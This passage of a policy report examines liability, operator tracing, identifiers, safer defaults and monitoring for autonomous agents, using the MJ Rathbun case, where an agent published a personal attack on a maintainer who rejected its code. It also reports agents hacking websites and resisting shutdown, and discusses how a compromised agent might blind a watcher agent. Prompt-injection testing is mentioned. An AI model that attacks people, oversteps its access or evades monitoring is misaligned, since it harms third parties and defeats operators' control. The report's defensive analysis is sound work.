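Negligence covers other kinds of harm. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, according to a state Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of AB 316. What counts as ordinary care for an agent is still unsettled. Official advice and OpenClaw's own warnings could help a court decide, and an operator who ignored both would have trouble claiming that the harm was unforeseeable. Publicity about earlier incidents also makes that claim harder to defend. But courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses,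 and few people would sue over something as minor as a place on a gym waitlist.

Computer misuse laws deal with deliberate misuse of these agents much better than with misalignment, because the main American and British offences generally require the accused to have meant to get into a system without permission. That describes the hacker who used agents to break into scores of websites, but not an operator whose agent unexpectedly exploits a flaw while booking a class. After the laboratories' models broke into other companies' systems, Stan (2026) found in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who was liable.

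Courts could also consider whether the developer is liable, as well as the operator. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so harm alone doesn't make a provider liable. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous the software is, the greater the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. This makes sense when a company sells the finished agent, but it is harder to apply to a home-built one, where the operator chose the persona, the permissions and perhaps a model that someone else had altered.

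### Finding the operator

All these claims require someone to sue. If Lee knows only the agent's username, his lawyer in the United States would typically have to:

1. Save copies of the posts and account pages before anyone deletes them.
2. Sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena to the website.
3. Show enough evidence of defamation to justify revealing an anonymous speaker, which courts in many states require.
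4. Use the email or network address that the website hands over to subpoena the next company, such as an email provider or the firm that rents out the agent's server.
5. Repeat this until a company has a real name or a payment record.

The process can cost more than the case is worth, and any company in the chain may have deleted its logs or be based in another country. An operator who runs an open-weights model at home is harder to find, because there is one fewer company that might have a record. The agent's other accounts still leave traces, so the operator is not necessarily anonymous. None of this helped Shambaugh in the first week, when the post was attracting readers.

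### Licences, providers and model hosts

Private rules can work faster than courts because a company can close an account in minutes. How well they work depends on whether the company controls something the operator needs.

Model licences are a weak safeguard. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence, which lets people modify the model and doesn't forbid removing its refusals. Meta's terms for recent Llama models prohibit defamatory content and deliberate removal of safety measures, but to enforce them Meta would have to find violators and take legal action. Uncensored Llama models are easy to find.

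Providers of hosted models have much more control. Anthropic's usage policy bans harassment no matter which scaffold sends the request, and Anthropic can suspend the account. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several providers, so if one had suspended the operator's account, the agent would have lost only some of its models.

Providers also write rules about scaffolds, though not always for safety reasons. In March, Anthropic limited the use of its subscriptions in open agent platforms, but customers could still pay per request. In response, Hugging Face published a guide that helped them move to open models, so a pricing rule may have made some agents less supervised.

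Hugging Face, the main model host, could make uncensored models harder to find. It hosts thousands of them, so it doesn't ban a model just for lacking refusals. When one of the largest republishers disappeared from the site, copies of its models survived elsewhere.

### Skill marketplaces and code-hosting sites

OpenClaw's maintainers enforce the rules of ClawHub, its skill marketplace. After a wave of malicious skills in early 2026, they arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check uploads. These scans probably catch crude malware, but nobody has measured how many dangerous skills still get through.

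GitHub's terms come closest to a rule about responsibility for agents. A program may not register an account, but a person may set up a "machine account" for it, accept the terms on its behalf and take responsibility for what it does. Under these terms, MJ Rathbun had a responsible human from the start. The rule didn't help Shambaugh much because GitHub requires only a valid email address from that person and doesn't publicly identify them.

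Matplotlib's rule about human involvement applied when the agent tried to get its code accepted. Volunteers enforce the rule by closing contributions, which they can do without knowing who is behind an account. The rule kept the agent's code out of the library, but Shambaugh was attacked for enforcing a policy that he had not written alone.

Other projects have gone further. Gentoo, a Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for security reports in early 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written ones. A complete ban is simple, but it is hard to enforce against an agent that doesn't disclose that it is one. Matplotlib's approach has the advantage that a reviewer can ask the human to explain a change and reject it if no human answers.

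### Identifiers linked to a responsible person

Chan and colleagues' proposal for agent identifiers would extend GitHub's idea across websites. An operator would register with an issuer, which would check their identity and give them a digital credential. The agent would attach the credential to its posts and requests, and a website could confirm that the credential was genuine without learning the operator's name. A victim could send a complaint through the issuer, and a court could order the issuer to reveal the name.

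In the Rathbun case, a credential identifying who was responsible for the account would have given Shambaugh someone to contact on the first day and might have made the operator more careful from the start. It would not have shown whether the operator ordered the attack, because it can't show who composed a particular post. It might also have achieved little by itself, since the operator knew about the criticism and still left the agent running.

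China is furthest along in giving agents digital identities. The May opinions propose exploring a registration platform with digital identities for agents and information about their developers. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that in June the country adopted a national standard that includes such identities, to encourage businesses to adopt agents.

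The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which covers agents' security, identity and communication protocols. Its standards would be voluntary, and its early work on identity focused on agents inside organisations. The standards could still affect people running agents at home if OpenClaw implemented them and large websites began to expect agents to follow them. The initiative was too new to have affected the Rathbun incident, which happened the same month.

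### Safer defaults

Most operators probably keep many of the settings they start with, so the developers of an agent framework have a lot of influence. Li, Li and Li (2026) argue in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine four properties: they read untrusted material, continue tasks on their own, accept extensions and have privileged access to a computer. Each property is manageable alone. They classify harm without an attacker as "harmful misoperation", in which the agent turns a vague goal into an action the user didn't intend. They haven't tested their approach experimentally, but it suggests that a good default would interrupt the agent just before it takes an action that is public or hard to undo.

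Requiring the operator's approval before public or irreversible acts is the default setting most likely to have prevented MJ Rathbun's attack, if the agent acted alone, because the operator would have seen the post first. It would not have helped if the operator wanted the attack. The software also has to recognise when an agent is publishing something. MJ Rathbun's blog was on GitHub, so publishing the attack used much the same commands as submitting code. The operator had also told the agent to respond without asking, and might have permanently approved everything within a day.

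**Spending limits** would have helped the owner of Lobstar Wilde, who lost tokens in one transfer, but would have done little for Shambaugh. A 1,100-word post is roughly 1,500 language-model tokens, which would cost about four cents even at $25 per million. A very tight daily limit might have ended the agent's run sooner, but the attack came early in the run.

A log that the agent can't alter, along with dated copies of SOUL.md, would have provided the history that Shambaugh asked for, including any order to attack him. It wouldn't have prevented anything, and the operator could have refused to share it. Logs also collect other people's private messages, so a framework should encrypt its logs and delete old ones.

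**An agent should have an off switch it can't reach.** This would have helped Summer Yue, who couldn't stop her agent from her phone. The switch should end the current conversation, stop scheduled jobs and withdraw the agent's passwords. MJ Rathbun's operator could already have shut down the agent's virtual machine but lacked the will to do so. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account, but that wouldn't have stopped it elsewhere.

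Operators can add protections themselves before the defaults change. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds. A security skill gives the agent written rules. It is easy to install, but it depends on the model following the rules, and someone can tell the agent to delete them. A plug-in enforces fixed rules inside OpenClaw whether or not the model follows them, but it can miss dangers its developers didn't anticipate. A "watcher" is a separate agent that monitors the first and can halt an action or require a human to confirm it.

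Liu and colleagues consider the watcher the safest because a compromised agent would find it harder to disable. That is plausible, but the watcher gets its information through skills and plug-ins inside OpenClaw, and an agent that could tamper with them might stop it from seeing what the agent does. The watcher also updates its own memory and skills, so in principle it could drift or pick up false memories too. In the Rathbun case, a watcher could have stopped a personal attack without asking the operator to approve every harmless post. But it would have needed a rule or the judgement to recognise that the post was harmful even though it was framed as an argument against discrimination.

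IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) applies Singapore's general framework for AI agents to OpenClaw, giving a government's view of how to set up such an agent.

### Tests before launch

A hobbyist can't repeat a laboratory's evaluation, but could spend an evening trying the failures that have already happened to others. Using dummy accounts and an invented blog, they could:

- Reject the agent's work rudely and see what it publishes.
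- Ask it, as a stranger, to delete something that belongs to its operator.
- Offer it a way to finish a task at another person's expense.
- Hide an instruction in an email and ask for a summary of the inbox.
- Switch the agent off, then check the next day whether any job has restarted.

Each test needs several runs. If an agent passes ten out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, using the usual 95% standard:

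1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

After 30 clean runs, the figure falls to about 10%. These tests therefore find common failures but miss rare ones. An operator who changes the model or the persona file has to repeat them.

The test of rejecting the agent's work matches almost exactly what happened to MJ Rathbun. If the agent's persona was already combative at launch, a few test runs might have produced a hostile post on a blog nobody read. If the persona became combative later, the agent would have passed a test at launch, giving false reassurance.

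### Reporting incidents

Home operators have no official place to report a harmful act by an agent that falls short of a catastrophe. A better system would accept reports of small incidents and near misses, along with the agent's persona file, memory and logs. It would also need to give operators a reason to report. One model is American aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can often avoid a penalty.

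Such a system would not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh. The operator might have used it to hand over records in confidence instead of publishing an anonymous account that nobody could check. Other operators could also have learned within days that a rejected contribution can lead an agent to attack. An operator who ordered the attack, however, would have had little reason to take part.

### Privacy and evasion

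The privacy objection to monitoring also applies to identifiers, since a database linking agents to names would be valuable to hackers and governments. Splitting the information reduces this danger, because the website receives only a credential and the issuer doesn't need to know what the agent does. But the issuer still holds the names, and its promise to release them only on a court's order protects people no better than that country's courts do.

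Malicious operators can also evade identification by leaving out the credential, borrowing someone else's or having the agent pose as a person. Websites could respond by giving identified agents more access and treating other automated accounts with suspicion, as email services do with messages from unknown senders. This would catch some careless operators and inconvenience some legitimate ones, but it would not stop a determined harasser. Identifiers might be most useful where an agent needs lasting trust, such as in a code project or a payment service, and least necessary for reading public web pages.

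### The costs of limiting open weights

Stricter laws on open-weight models would address the two set-ups in which no provider can intervene. Such laws would also take useful tools from researchers, people who want privacy, and defenders such as Hugging Face, which needed an open model after the July attack. A ban in one country wouldn't remove existing copies or bind developers elsewhere, including the Chinese companies that produce the leading open models.

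Supporters of limits on releasing model weights can reply that future models matter more than existing copies, and that a developer can't undo a release that turns out badly. This argument is serious when applied to hacking and biological weapons. It is much weaker at present for agents that harm people without being asked, because none of the best-documented incidents is known to have involved modified weights. Requiring developers to test how their models behave after tampering would be far less burdensome than a ban and would produce some of the missing evidence.

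### Rules that only the willing follow

Voluntary rules attract the people who need them least. In November 2026, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent adopted a self-discipline convention on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The convention covers security, governance and user protection, but hobbyists who have never heard of it have not committed to following it. Guides to safe installation likewise mostly reach people who are already looking for one.

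This objection matters less if carelessness causes more harm than malice, as several of the incidents suggest. Yue wanted her agent to wait for approval, and Bird tried to undo the cancellation. Operators like them would probably have accepted a safer default, which would not have required them to read or sign anything. Rules restrain an operator who wants to cause harm only if other people can enforce them without the operator's cooperation. Matplotlib's maintainers could reject MJ Rathbun's code without knowing who ran it, but they had no such power over the agent's blog.
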